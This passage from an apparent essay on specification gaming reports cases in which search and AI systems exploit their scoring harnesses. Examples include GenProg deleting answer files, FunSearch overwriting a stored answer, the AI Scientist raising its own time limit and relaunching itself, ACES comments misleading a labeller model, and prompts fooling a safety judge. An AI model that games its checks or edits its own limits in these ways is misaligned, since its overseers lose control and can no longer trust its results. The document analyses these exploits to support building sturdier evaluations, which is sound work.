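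Search that exploits faults in software can also be used to test it. Lehman and colleagues credit Feldt's experience with the aircraft brakes as an early influence on search-based software engineering, which includes using evolution to test programs. Rewarding curiosity seems well suited to testing, where there is no particular level to win, but it depends on how different something must be to count as new. When Peter Whidden tried to train an agent to play Pokémon Red, he rewarded it whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from those it had already seen. The agent left the first room quickly and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and people kept producing new pictures. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference. A testing agent with too low a threshold would likewise spend its time watching animations that have no faults.

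### When the test is the weak part

The programs above are mostly well separated from whatever scores them. But when a search evolves computer code, the scoring harness has to run each candidate, which may give the candidate access to the harness.

In one early case, a GenProg experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, so the test had nothing to compare against and gave every program full marks.

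Selection probably hadn't refined this strategy, because a single accidental deletion ruined the test for the whole population and gave the program responsible no advantage over the others. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. Making the files read-only would prevent the deletion, but even a perfectly secure computer would let a program sleep.

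Researchers built a StarCraft II benchmark in which each unit of an army learns to fight under its own controller. In early experiments the rewards rose steadily, and the team thought the units were learning to win. When they looked at the battles, they found that the units had learned to run out of the area in which the learning system controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite competently. Both the game and its AI worked as designed, and the weakness was in how the learning system connected to them. The researchers stopped the handover by changing what happened at the boundary.

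FunSearch, a DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, produced both a valid surprise and several exploits. A language model writes and modifies short programs, and an evaluator runs them and keeps the best. The main task was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team hadn't expected to do so well with such simple language models.

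Some of the programs also treated positions four places apart in the same way, so they gave equal priority to points that differed only by a certain kind of rotation. The researchers found that the resulting set had this symmetry and restricted the search to symmetric sets. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound for the problem. The evaluator could confirm each set by checking that no three points lay on a line, so nobody had to trust the program that produced it.

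The exploits targeted the evaluator. Programs altered their own inputs or variables they shared with the rest of the system. Some returned complex numbers where the scoring code was written for real ones, and others returned lists of identical values that the scoring code didn't handle properly. In one case, a program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with something easier to match. Novikov thinks such problems are particularly likely when a system asks a language model for code and then runs the code to judge it.

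He doesn't say how often they occurred, so we can't tell from FunSearch whether exploits outnumber discoveries. Dharna and colleagues write that the best-known successes of AI in science so far, including DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve, rely on carefully stated problems and strong checks. If so, published successes will tend to come from the projects with the soundest harnesses, and will make exploits seem rarer in this kind of search than they are.

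The AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results, had two hours for each run of its code. In one case, when the experiments hit the limit, the system edited the code to raise it to four hours instead of making the experiments faster. In another, it added a command that made the script relaunch itself, and the script kept starting new copies until it crashed. The developers say that this happened "occasionally" while the system generated hundreds of papers, but they don't give a more precise rate.

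No software failed, because the system had permission to edit the file that contained the limit. The flaw was in the setup, as it was with GenProg's files and FunSearch's stored answer. Lean's design avoids this flaw. Its developers assume that whatever produces a proof may be faulty or malicious, and de Moura insists that the kernel must reject bad proofs on its own, in its own process. A harness could do the same by running the candidate on one machine and copying only its output to a second machine, which would hold the answers and the clock.

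Separation doesn't help if the judge can be misled by what it reads. A system called ACES evolves programming puzzles to fill an archive with every combination of skills. One language model writes the puzzles, and another labels the skills each one requires. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described simple scripts as needing advanced skills. The second model labelled the scripts accordingly, and the archive filled up with puzzles that looked highly varied. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code.

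Rainbow Teaming evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers, and used another model to judge how likely each answer was to be unsafe. Some prompts became so strange that the judge classified safe answers as unsafe. Rainbow Teaming then switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one by one, which was harder to fool. Both judges were learned approximations of human judgement, and they failed because the inputs were unfamiliar, not because their code had a bug. The learned simulator of ANYmal failed in much the same way when the robot began to fall.

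### Agents on real systems

When an AI agent works on live websites or a company's computers, an unintended action can have real effects. GPT-4 used a human worker on a real job website to get past a CAPTCHA, but it had more help than the story suggests.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the idea of hiring someone and the account on the website. One of them also clicked the links and typed the text, because GPT-4 couldn't browse the web. Dharna and colleagues note that the press first presented this as a model hiring someone on its own initiative.

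This hardly counts as a software bug, because the job website did what it was built to do. If an agent can get past a restriction, the restriction may have been badly built, or it may have been an instruction that nothing enforced. People mostly obey such instructions, so designers may not notice that the software lets users ignore them.

Reports of such incidents can't show how common they are because, like the collected anecdotes, they leave out uneventful cases. A company can publish only the incidents it detects, and it chooses which of those to describe. The reports also can't be used to estimate what share of surprises are valid solutions, because an agent that finds an unexpected but acceptable way to do its job doesn't cause an incident to report.

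### What sturdier software would change

If programmers removed every bug, so that each program did exactly what its specification required, the endless first level of Q\*bert would disappear, along with the tic-tac-toe crashes and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. But the NetHack agent would still eat the mould, GenProg's programs would still sleep, and the AI Scientist would still be able to edit its time limit. Move 37 and the strange code in the Unique Games proof would remain too. The strong form of the simulator-bug explanation wrongly predicts that all these surprises would disappear.

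Removing unnecessary permissions, such as the ability to write to the answer files, reach the evaluator's memory or alter the clock, would also eliminate most of the exploits of test harnesses. This matters more as searches improve, because they can find loopholes that earlier agents missed, as happened in NetHack.

But designers can't always tell in advance which permissions are unnecessary. The AI Scientist has to be able to change code, because that is how it tests ideas. Hodjat's rule sets were so short because they could rely on the order of evaluation. If Ray had stopped Tierra's programs from running each other's code, there would have been no parasites or hyper-parasites, and he would have had much less to study.
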